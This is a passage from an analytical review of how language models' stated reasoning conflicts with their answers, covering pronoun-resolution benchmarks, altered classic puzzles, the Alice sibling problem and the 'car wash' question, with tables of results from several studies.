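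On 200 WinoBias sentences that go against gender stereotypes, GPT-3.5 gave 35 right answers after wrong reasoning when it reasoned first without examples. Of these, 83 per cent relied on a shortcut, such as the gender of the pronoun or the position of a word. With examples, it still gave 30 such answers, but only 20 per cent relied on a shortcut, and most of the rest used circular reasoning. Wrong answers after correct reasoning rose from 20 to 44. Part of that rise may come from the definition of self-contradiction, which counts a wrong answer only if the reasoning before it is correct. If the examples correct the reasoning but not the answer, a case that did not count before now counts.

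Liu and colleagues also found that higher accuracy went with a lower self-contradiction rate across all the models and question sets (a correlation of −0.63). The relationship was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5 or Mistral 7B taken separately. They argue from this that accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a model reasons.

### Reasoning written after the answer

The paper's main results come from prompts that ask for the answer before the reasoning. Because the reasoning comes second, it cannot have influenced the answer. The results therefore show how often a model's justification fails to fit an answer it has already given, not how often a model reasons its way to one person and then names another.

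The reason-first results, which can show this, are in an appendix. There too, examples did not make GPT-3.5 reliably more consistent. With examples, its inconsistency rate fell from 40 to 22 per cent on WinoGender but rose from 34 to 38 per cent on WinoBias. Putting the reasoning first did not reliably help either. On WinoBias, the inconsistency rate was six points higher with the reasoning first than with the answer first, both with and without examples.

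The researchers describe the two sets of results as similar, but one of Claude 3 Opus's scores on WinoBias is an exception. Without examples, 10 per cent of its traces counted as self-contradictory when the answer came first and 64 per cent when the reasoning came first. With the reasoning first, 32 of its 50 traces counted as self-contradictory but only five of its answers were wrong, so at least 27 of those 32 traces ended in the right answer.

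Unless the figure of 64 per cent is a misprint, Claude was mostly naming the right person but giving reasons that the labellers did not accept. The figure does not mean that Claude contradicted itself in most of its answers. With six examples, the rate fell from 64 to 8 per cent, and accuracy fell from 90 to 86 per cent. Claude seems to have learned from the examples what an acceptable explanation looks like, but little about pronouns.

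### Incomplete and circular reasoning

To find out what was going wrong, Liu and colleagues labelled a larger sample of 2,126 traces from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, using the prompt with six examples and the answer first. The sample covered 353 WinoBias sentences, each in both versions, and 357 WinoGrande questions. Two of the authors did the labelling. They agreed closely on the 200 traces they both labelled (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), and each remaining trace had a single labeller.

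They divided correct reasoning that precedes a wrong answer into two categories:

- **Evidence missing.** The model uses only part of the sentence. In one question, a carpenter had to hire an assistant "because he was a friend of a friend". The model decided that "he" was the carpenter because the carpenter did the hiring, and never mentioned the friend.
- **Incomplete reasoning.** The model covers all the evidence but does not connect it to the answer. For the same question, another trace correctly explained that the carpenter hired the assistant because of their mutual connection. It never said which of them "he" was, and the answer was again the carpenter.

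The expected answer is the assistant, though the question is not a very good one, because if the assistant is a friend of a friend of the carpenter, then the carpenter is also a friend of a friend of the assistant. The convention that a reason for hiring someone is normally a fact about the person hired favours the assistant.

Wrong reasoning that precedes a right answer has three categories:

- **Questionable cause.** The model relies on something irrelevant, such as the gender of the pronoun or which person the sentence mentions first.
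- **Wrong context knowledge.** The model misreads the question. One trace claimed that a guard was the only person in a sentence that also mentioned a writer.
- **Begging the question.** The model assumes what it is supposed to show. An analyst walks to a cashier "because she needed to make a deposit", and the model argues that since the analyst is the one who needed to make a deposit, "she" is the analyst.

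The table shows how the self-contradictory WinoBias traces divide among these categories. The paper's shares do not add up to exactly 100 per cent. Its WinoGrande figures are unusable because all six shares are the same for both models despite different totals, which looks like a copying error.

| | GPT-3.5, against stereotype | GPT-3.5, with stereotype | Mistral 7B, against stereotype | Mistral 7B, with stereotype |
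|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradictory traces, out of 353 | 129 | 196 | 163 | 113 |
| Evidence missing | 8.0% | 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 16.8% | 4.6% | 45.4% | 9.4% |
| Questionable cause | 2.7% | 14.4% | 1.8% | 11.2% |
| Begging the question | 67.1% | 80.0% | 28.2% | 72.0% |
| Wrong context knowledge | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Open contradiction | 0.8% | 0% | 20.9% | 0.8% |

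Open contradictions like the one about the cleaner were extremely rare for GPT-3.5. On the sentences that go against the stereotype, it produced one in 129 traces (0.8 per cent), while Mistral 7B produced about 34.

Most of GPT-3.5's cases were circular arguments for the right answer, and it is debatable how serious these are. A person asked about the analyst might well give the same explanation without saying that customers make deposits and cashiers take them. The argument is circular as written, but it could also be read as leaving out an obvious step. Lee and Hockenmaier call judgements about missing steps subjective, and most of the headline rate here depends on that judgement.

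The trace about the cleaner has the same weakness. It begins with the claim that the farmer brought the dirt, which already answers the question, and contains no argument for that claim. If the model had then concluded that "she" was the farmer, the labellers could still have classed the trace as self-contradictory, this time for begging the question.

Counting only incomplete reasoning and open contradictions gives a better estimate of how often a model states the facts correctly but reaches the wrong answer. For sentences that go against the stereotype, the count is about 23 of 353 traces for GPT-3.5 (7 per cent, compared with a headline rate of 37) and about 108 for Mistral 7B (31 per cent, compared with 46). For sentences that fit the stereotype, it is about 9 for GPT-3.5 and 12 for Mistral 7B. The two versions of a sentence differ only in the pronoun, so the stereotype probably accounts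 for much of the gap between the counts.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that incomplete reasoning may occur because the model starts with the first person in the sentence, reaches a conclusion about that person too soon, and never considers the second. The cleaner, the guard and the carpenter fit this explanation, since each comes first in the sentence and is the wrong answer. But the gender stereotype also favours each of them, so these examples cannot separate the effect of order from that of the stereotype.

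Prompting the model to consider both people did not solve the problem. In a smaller experiment, the researchers took 60 questions that the model had answered correctly and asked it to test each reading in turn before choosing. It chose correctly only about two-thirds of the time. In one question, an analyst loved getting haircuts from a hairdresser "because she could sit on a comfy chair". The model rejected the hairdresser as the referent of "she", because the analyst was the one getting the haircut, and accepted the analyst. When asked for a final decision, it repeated that "she" must be the person getting the haircut and that this was the analyst, but then chose the hairdresser.

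### Why asking again misses circular arguments

Labelling traces by hand is slow, so the researchers tried three ways to automate it. The simplest was to ask the question again with the model's reasoning attached, without its conclusion. If the new answer differed from the original, the trace counted as self-contradictory. The other two methods used GPT-4 as a judge. In one, it gave a single yes-or-no verdict after seeing six labelled cases. In the other, it checked for each kind of wrong reasoning separately, and a formula combined the results.

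Removing the conclusion from the trace and asking the model again should work well on the cleaner and the farmer. The trace still includes the statement that the farmer brought the dirt, so a model that reads it should now answer "the farmer", and the changed answer exposes the contradiction. The method cannot work on the analyst and the cashier, because the trace still includes the claim that the analyst needed to make a deposit, which restates the conclusion. The model gives the same answer as before, so the method does not detect the error.

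The method also raises false alarms. When the reasoning is incomplete but the original answer was right, the remaining text may not determine an answer, and the model may switch to the wrong person.

Liu and colleagues scored each method with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged traces that are self-contradictory with the share of self-contradictory traces that the method flags. The last row of this table, which is not from the paper, shows the score for a rule that flags every trace, calculated from the totals above using the usual definition of F1.

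| Method | GPT-3.5, against stereotype | GPT-3.5, with stereotype | Mistral 7B, against stereotype | Mistral 7B, with stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4, single verdict | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4, category by category | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Flagging every trace | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Asking again did worst where circular arguments were most common and best on the Mistral 7B traces with many incomplete arguments. Its low scores are partly a result of the broad definition, because a method for finding answers that the reasoning does not support will miss right answers with circular support. Later tools keep the basic idea. *TrAC* (2026), for example, has the model answer again from its finished trace to estimate whether its original answer was correct.

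In the best-known result, GPT-4 scored 0.522 on GPT-3.5's traces, compared with 0.667 for four computer science students who labelled 150 samples. GPT-4's score is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because flagging everything would have scored slightly higher. The category-by-category method also requires the right answer in advance, because its formula treats any wrong answer with no detected fault as correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. The students had the right answers too, so neither score shows how well a judge could spot these errors when the right answer is unknown.

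Even the students' score is modest given how closely the two authors had agreed. The students worked from written definitions and six examples of each category, which evidently did not convey everything the authors had in mind. GPT-4 had trouble even with open contradictions, the most clear-cut category, scoring 0.28 on those in Mistral 7B's traces that go against the stereotype.

### Newer models on the same kind of question

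More recent studies of pronoun questions mostly measure accuracy or bias. They do not repeat this labelling, and none of those discussed here tests a frontier model from 2026. They do show that the questions still cause trouble for smaller models. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, gave WinoBias to five open models from 2024 and 2025 with an instruction to reason step by step. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

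| Model | With stereotype | Against stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.7 | 70.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 94.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.7 | 90.0 |

Within the Qwen family, the gap shrinks from 20 points to under 7 as the models get larger. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias of Llama 3 8B on WinoBias, but the model still applied the same stereotypes to the occupations.

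Marcuzzi and colleagues then added mistakes typical of English learners, such as wrong prepositions and verb forms. When mistakes affected about 30 per cent of the words, accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points on sentences that fit the stereotype and by 9 to 11 points on sentences that went against it. For example, when given "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", Mistral Small correctly answered "housekeeper" all ten times, because the carpenter was the one helping. After the researchers added mistakes to the sentence, it answered "carpenter" eight times out of ten, reasoning in one trace that "housekeeper" typically refers to a woman. It still answered correctly when the same garbled sentence had "her" instead of "him", so the meaning was evidently still recoverable.

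In that trace, the answer is wrong but consistent with the reasoning, because it follows from the stereotype stated there. The cleaner trace includes the relevant fact and no stereotype, but its answer contradicts the reasoning. If gender influenced that answer, the text doesn't show it.

Models trained to reason at length also make these errors. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six open models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on traces from its reasoning model R1, mostly about mathematics, code and logic. Accuracy on six sets of pronoun questions rose by 31 per cent in relative terms, but most models still did only slightly better than guessing on the sets where guessing is possible. Some of the gain came from following instructions better, since most of the original models had not been trained to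 do so.

Gautam also read the reasoning behind 116 answers that had become correct after the training, and judged 78 per cent of it plausible. The rest would count as wrong reasoning with a right answer. In one case, Keith's pronouns were co/co/cos/coself, and the model had to choose the one that completes "convince ___ to go out with friends". Its reasoning was that "co" probably meant a couple of people and that Keith would like to see a couple of close friends. It answered "co", which is correct.

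Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, looked more directly for answers that depart from the reasoning. They used questions about gender stereotypes that give too little information to answer, so the right choice is always some version of "cannot be determined". They followed the two-stage "Let's think step by step" procedure, labelled 257 traces by hand and trained classifiers to label another 27,308. Logically sound reasoning was about as common before biased answers as before correct ones. One of their labels, "dissociation", which covers both answers that conflict with the reasoning and answers chosen at random, occurred alongside biased answers.

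The reasoning model in their study, QwQ, reasoned soundly less often than Qwen2.5 32B, an ordinary model of about the same size. Pearman and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, in which a model reasons for longer than it needs to and introduces errors. But they gave every model the same length limit and acknowledge that the limit may have cut off longer responses. QwQ may have had to answer from unfinished reasoning, as GPT-3 did in the problem about Wendy's chocolate bars.

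## Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

In the pronoun questions, a gender stereotype may have suggested an answer that the sentence ruled out. A famous puzzle can also suggest a wrong answer when its conditions change, because the original solution probably appears many times in a model's training data. Researchers test for this by changing one fact in the puzzle so that the answer becomes obvious, then checking whether the model gives the new answer or the old one.

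*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The puzzle is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colour counts by 0 or 3. For one colour to take over, the other two counts must both reach zero, so they would have to start a multiple of 3 apart, and no two of 13, 15 and 17 are. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can pair off with the 15 yellow ones and all turn maroon.

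### A boat with room for everyone

Another of their puzzles has four people and 20 kg of supplies crossing a river in a boat that holds 100 kg. Alex weighs 90 kg, Brook 80, Chris 60 and Dusty 40. Malek and colleagues raised the limit to 300 kg. The whole load weighs 290 kg, so one crossing is enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, answered five. Its trace went like this:

1. It added up the weights correctly and noted that 290 kg was "within the 300kg limit".
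2. In the same sentence, it wrote that they could not all go at once because the boat could carry only 300 kg.
3. It planned a shuttle. Chris and Dusty cross, Dusty returns, Alex and Brook cross, Chris returns, and finally Chris, Dusty and the supplies cross.
4. It argued that fewer crossings would not do. With Alex and Brook aboard, it wrote, the boat has only 130 kg to spare, which is too little for Chris, Dusty and the supplies. It had just put their weight at 120 kg.

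The model stated the changed fact and did the calculation that answers the question, but then contradicted the result twice, although its final answer matches the plan in step 3.

The old puzzle, with its 100 kg limit, takes nine crossings, so five is wrong for that version too. Alex has to cross alone in the boat and Brook can share it only with the supplies, so Chris and Dusty have to keep bringing it back. Claude's plan puts Alex and Brook in the boat together, at 170 kg, which the old limit forbids. Claude used the new limit to load the boat but kept the old idea that someone must ferry it back and forth.

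Mixtures like this appear elsewhere too. The notes to a public collection of altered riddles, copied on Ecosyste.ms, mention answers that alternate between conflicting lines of thought.

### Traces that alter or omit the changed fact

Many wrong answers to altered puzzles are a different kind of failure, because the model never states the new fact correctly. An old riddle describes a group with two ducks in front of a duck, two behind a duck and one in the middle, and asks how many there are. The answer is three, swimming in a line. Malek and colleagues changed the riddle to two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, which makes five ducks. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 misread the premise and answered three, explaining that the chicken was one of the ducks, nicknamed "Chicken".

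A trace can also leave out the changed condition. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked o1 how long a boat that does 15 km/h in still water would take to return after drifting downstream for eight hours on a 3 km/h current. A drifting boat moves at the speed of the current, so it has gone 24 km, and returning against the current at 12 km/h takes two hours. But o1 solved the usual version, in which the boat sails downstream at 18 km/h, and put the distance at 144 km and the return trip at 12 hours. Neither its answer nor the published summary of its thinking mentions drifting.

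Only the Claude transcript clearly shows the failure this report is about, because Claude stated the decisive fact correctly and still drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the duck and drifting examples, the model may have misread the question.

### How often models give the wrong answer

Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and wrote a trivial version of each, which they call an unpuzzle. They tested ten models. These are the percentages of correct answers for eight of them:

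| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |

Every model scored lower on the easy versions, by between 13 points (o3) and 62 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). The instructions for writing an unpuzzle included checking that large models still got it wrong, and trying again if the models got it right. The scores therefore show that it isn't hard to find altered puzzles that models get wrong, but they don't measure how often a model would fail on one that nobody had picked for its difficulty.

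Four people marked the answers by hand and read the solutions from eight of the models, looking for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. They left out the solutions from o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often returned little more than a final answer. Of o1's 39 wrong answers, 32 contained such assumptions or steps, and in 22 of those the solution was almost exactly the one for the original puzzle. The readers did not record how many solutions restated the changed fact, so we can't tell from this study how common the Claude pattern is.

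Yan and colleagues built a larger set in Chinese, RoR-Bench, with 158 pairs of text problems, most at primary school level. (Another 57 pairs are about images.) Their rules for changing a problem were stricter in one respect, since the new version had to require a completely different solution and have only one reasonable answer. Accuracy on the changed problems was 52 percentage points lower on average, and about 60 points lower for some of the best models. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 86.5 to 22.7 per cent, o3-mini from 86.0 to 24.9 and o1 from 86.1 to 29.9.

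Longer reasoning made little difference here. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.8 per cent on the changed problems without its long thinking process and 25.1 per cent with it. Part of the drop comes from 32 changed problems that have no solution, such as finding a ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance. The models nearly always invented a solution, and o1 recognised only 14 per cent of these problems as unsolvable. If these problems were excluded, o1's score on the changed problems would still be only about 34 per cent.

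RoR-Bench scores only final answers, which GPT-4o compared with the official ones. Apart from a few published transcripts, the paper does not analyze the models' reasoning. GPT-4o needed a firm instruction not to question the official answer, because without it GPT-4o tended to dispute the altered problem instead of marking the answer wrong.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) introduces 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. It reports that the strongest models solved the originals with near-perfect accuracy. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4 and GPT-4o 29.5. Five smaller open models scored between 22.1 and 49.7 per cent.

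They also read 50 traces sentence by sentence, ten from each of the open models, and separated the premise of each step from its conclusion. One of their labels, "deductive failure", means that a correct premise led to a wrong conclusion, which is close to the subject of this report. But the paper's discussion combines it with "compounded failure", where the premise was wrong as well. Together the two made up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of sentences (not of traces), depending on the model. This analysis did not include any of the larger models.

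### The Riddle Riddle and the models of 2026

The newest of these tests, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), includes models released in 2026. It uses 30 riddles from the internet, with the trick removed from each. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation.

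The researchers asked nine models each question ten times and gave 100 adults a selection of the questions. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models and for the adults. The last column shows how many of the 30 original riddles each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40 per cent of the text.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles completed from memory |
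|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3% |
| Adults | 50.5 | 80.5 | not tested |

Models still failed this way in early 2026, at least when they answered briefly. Of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the original riddles and worst on the altered ones. Across all nine, 90.8 per cent of the errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake on only about 3 per cent of its attempts.

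The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used its thinking mode. They explicitly switched that mode off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. The results show how current models do when they answer more or less at once, but not how the same models would do after a long reasoning trace. On the older sets, reasoning models ranged from clearly better (o3 on the unpuzzles) to no better (RoR-Bench).

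A model judge labelled each response as literal or inventive, and a person checked 240 of the labels. A one-sentence explanation is too short to show whether the tested model misread the changed fact or contradicted it, so this study can't distinguish the two either.

### Remembered solutions, assumed typos and unclear questions

All of these researchers suspect that the models recall a stored solution instead of working out a new one. The most direct sign is the leftovers from old puzzles in o1's wrong answers. Malek and colleagues also tested this by keeping the logic of an unpuzzle and changing the story. The chameleons became football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. Whenever fans of two different clubs meet, they switch to the third. If a model fails on the chameleons but gets the football fans right, the logic can't be the cause of the failure. On 64 puzzles,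 GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33 to 52 per cent with the new story and o1's from 50 to 59, and all nine models in this comparison improved.

The gain is probably somewhat inflated. Malek and colleagues had o1 or a Gemini Flash model write the new stories, and kept a story only if the model that wrote it could solve it. The unpuzzles had gone through the opposite filter, which favored puzzles that models got wrong.

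*The Riddle Riddle* tested how well models could complete riddles from memory. The more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on originals and by 0.76 on altered riddles. Memory isn't the only factor, however, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed equally many riddles from memory, but Gemini scored more than 50 points higher on the altered ones. Gemini evidently had the old solutions available and mostly didn't use them where they no longer fitted.

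A more charitable reading is that the model treats the changed fact as a typo and answers the question the user seems to have meant, as people often do. The evidence above also fits this reading, because a model can treat a change as a typo only if it has learned the original puzzle, and a new story has no original version.

Yan and colleagues tested whether models were taking the changes for typos by telling them that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the literal wording. Scores on the changed problems rose by only about five points on average, although o1 gained 11 and GPT-4.5 gained about as much. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* problems from 81.9 to 44.4 per cent. In one case, the model declined to judge whether a game was fair because the question hadn't defined fairness. Assumed typos therefore seem to explain some of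 the errors but not most of them, unless models also ignore the instruction. They don't explain the Claude transcript, because a model that took 300 kg for a misprint of 100 kg would not have put 170 kg in the boat.

Some of the altered questions are unclear. In one RoR-Bench problem, two cars leave two cities and drive away from each other, so they never meet. The English translation has them travelling "in opposite directions", which also describes two cars heading towards each other, an ambiguity mentioned in GPT-4.5's answer. The Chinese wording, literally "back to back", is much clearer. In a variant from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day "without getting a single fur wet". The intended explanation appears to be that the dog is bald. This is closer to a new riddle than a trivial question, so a model could get it wrong without recalling the original.

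*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026), which re-examines a different comprehension test, reports that people and weaker models both struggle with questions that invite extra inferences. Fascendini and colleagues allowed for such ambiguity by accepting any alternative answer that made logical sense. For example, a model that called the horse Sunday and had the cowboy leave on a Monday got full marks. The nine models still averaged only 50.7 per cent on the altered riddles, so unclear wording can't account for much of the gap.

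Fascendini and colleagues also consider the objection that expecting a trick is rational, since nearly every question that looks like a riddle contains one. They reply that, rational or not, the model has not checked whether this particular question needs a trick. The objection helps explain how training could produce the habit, but the answer is still wrong.

### A container anyone can see into

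When one word changes, other things besides recall can go wrong. Psychologists test whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. In a version for language models, a container holds ice cream but its label says "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label and is delighted. The model is asked which of the two she loves eating. The answer is jam, because she has only the label to go on. If the container is transparent, she can see what is inside, so the answer becomes ice cream.

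GPT-4 gave the right answer for the transparent version only about 20 per cent of the time. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025) found a more specific problem behind what looks like another case of repeating the familiar answer. They took 14 stories, spelled out one missing inference at a time, and ran each version 20 times.

| What the story adds | GPT-4's accuracy |
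|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining what "transparent" means did not help GPT-4. Saying that Anna recognised the contents solved most of the problem, while a sentence of the same length about the label barely helped. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was failing to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container knows what is in it. A model that was repeating "jam" from memory should have gained less from the sentence about Anna recognising the contents. But that sentence nearly gives the answer, and the result for "visualises" suggests that drawing attention to the contents accounts for part of the gain.

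The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are old models, and limited them to very short answers, so there are no reasoning traces to read. But it offers another way to understand the boat transcript, which is that stating a fact and using it are separate steps, and a model can do the first without the second.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) presents the best-known problem of this general type: Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and all the children have the same parents. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is *M* + 1, because his sisters are Alice and her *M* sisters. The number of brothers doesn't matter. This problem has no famous original with a different answer.

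The obvious mistake is to leave out Alice. With four sisters and one brother, a trace containing it might read:

> Alice has 4 sisters and 1 brother. Her brother has the same sisters as she does. So he has 4 sisters. Answer: 4.

The premises are correct and the answer matches the reasoning. The mistake is in the middle sentence, because Alice counts as one of her brother's sisters but not as one of her own.

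Accuracy varied greatly with the numbers in the question. GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother (the answer is 5), and almost always right when she had four brothers and one sister (the answer is 2). This difference appeared with three different prompts, including one that told the model to think carefully. The two versions also list the sisters and brothers in a different order, so the numbers may not fully explain the difference. Averaged over four versions, GPT-4o scored 59 per cent, Claude 3 Opus 51 and GPT-4 48, while most other models of that generation scored far below 40.

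The researchers then changed only the final question, asking how many girls there were in total, which is also *M* + 1. Models that had scored close to zero did well, and the swings mostly disappeared. These models could count Alice among the girls but failed when the question had to be answered from her brother's position.

A program extracted the final number from each reply, but the researchers also read some of the traces. Weak models occasionally reached the right number through mistakes that cancelled out, and the researchers marked those answers wrong. They also found that on the hard versions the most frequent answer was often wrong, so asking many times and taking the majority answer would not help.

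Memory can have the opposite effect here, making a model look better than it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the problem had appeared online and answered nearly every version correctly. It then did badly on a similar problem, unpublished at the time, that mentions both Alice and her brother Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues reproduced this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 per cent on most versions of that problem but stayed low on the similar one. Leaked examples could therefore explain Claude's results, though the experiment doesn't show that they do.

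Reasoning models did better, but their scores still swung from version to version. On a variant about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 per cent and o1-mini 53. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning traces scored 0.3 per cent, although it solved 94 per cent of MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 per cent across this and two harder variants, with only small swings. Their training data is secret, so Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that it included similar problems.

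## The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four chat assistants a one-line question. He wanted to wash his car and the car wash was 50 metres away, so should he walk or drive? All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to Kévin's Mastodon post, which drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News.

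Unlike the altered riddles, this question had no famous original whose solution a model could repeat. It gives a short distance, which would normally settle whether to walk, but omits the fact that overrides it. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a hidden constraint, a condition that the user doesn't state but that any workable answer must meet.

The question does not state that the car has to be at the car wash, so a model can answer wrongly without contradicting its own reasoning. For example, "50 metres is a short walk and walking saves fuel, so walk" leaves out the fact that matters, but the answer is consistent with the reasons given. This report is about the much rarer case in which a model writes that the car has to be at the car wash and then contradicts that premise by recommending walking.

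*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes how Wunderlich tested the question for Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a reasoning field. On a single try, 42 of the 53 chose walking. Over ten tries, five models chose driving every time and 33 never did. Most of the wrong answers included remarks about fuel, exercise and the environment but didn't mention how the car would get to the car wash.

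Some right answers also overlooked that the car had to be at the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them would supposedly pollute more than a 50-metre drive. In ten later tries, it gave the same argument but chose walking every time. If Wunderlich's description is accurate, those ten replies are unusual reasoning–answer mismatches, because the argument supports driving, the right answer, for a bad reason, and the model then chooses walking.

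### Replies that mention the car and still recommend walking

In the raw data that Opper published, Claude Opus 4.1 chose walking all ten times. In three of those replies it wrote "you'll need to drive it there anyway for the actual washing", then added that walking made sense for an initial trip to look around, prepare or pay. In two others it justified walking by saying that the user would have to walk back after dropping off the car, which makes sense only if the user drove there.

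The model added the initial trip, which the user hadn't mentioned. With this addition, the reply can recommend walking without quite contradicting the premise that the car has to get to the car wash. But the user asked about washing the car, which would still be at home if they walked.

Jo gives a rough idea of how common such replies are. In 120 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5, spread over six prompts, the model failed to recommend driving 58 times. About 70 per cent of the failures treated the question as one about distance, and another 20 per cent added reasons such as saving fuel. The remaining 10 per cent, about six replies, stated that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One included the line, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive."

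The six prompts had very different effects. With no instructions, the model never recommended driving in 20 tries. When the prompt told it to work through the situation, task, action and result, a method called STAR that job candidates use in interviews, it recommended driving in 17 of 20. In all 17, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it had described the task in terms of the person.

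Another prompt left out STAR and instead supplied facts about the user, including that the car was in the driveway. With that prompt, the model recommended driving in only 6 of 20 tries. As in the boat puzzle, the model often answered wrongly even when it had the decisive fact.

### An answer given before the reasoning

The same scheme failed in a follow-up the next month. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested it on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, both alone in a ten-line prompt and inside the prompt of InterviewMate, a product that coaches people during job interviews. The InterviewMate prompt is more than 60 lines long and includes a profile of the candidate, so Jo tried it with two profiles.

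| Prompt | Scored as "drive" | Mentions that the car must be there | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterviewMate, first profile | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| InterviewMate, second profile | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| STAR alone | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| STAR alone, repeated | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

With the second profile, seven replies mentioned the constraint, but the scoring program counted only two of them as "drive". The other five may contain the contradiction, though some of them may not have said "walk", because the program could also mark a reply as ambiguous. It counted four other replies as "drive" that didn't mention the constraint.

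Jo blames the order of the model's output, and the main evidence is one reply from a separate manual test. The reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." Next came a STAR analysis, which included a suggestion to walk over first to confirm and drive the car there afterwards. The model then wrote that the user has to drive because the car is what needs washing, and ended with advice to drive.

An answer-first instruction could easily produce this. When the model has to open with its answer, it has only the prompt to go on, which mentions a distance of 50 metres and does not mention that the car has to come along. "Walk" is then the likelier word. The analysis that follows may bring out the constraint, but "Walk" stays in the reply, so the model has to defend the word, ignore it or contradict it. If the reasoning comes first, a sentence such as "the car has to be at the car wash" is already part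 of the input when the model chooses between the two words, and "drive" becomes much more probable. (A model may also settle on an answer internally before it writes one, which researchers test with probes.)

In this reply, the analysis after "Walk" gives reasons against that answer and ends by reversing it. Jo describes the analysis as post-hoc rationalisation, but it is closer to a correction, which anyone who read only the first line would miss.

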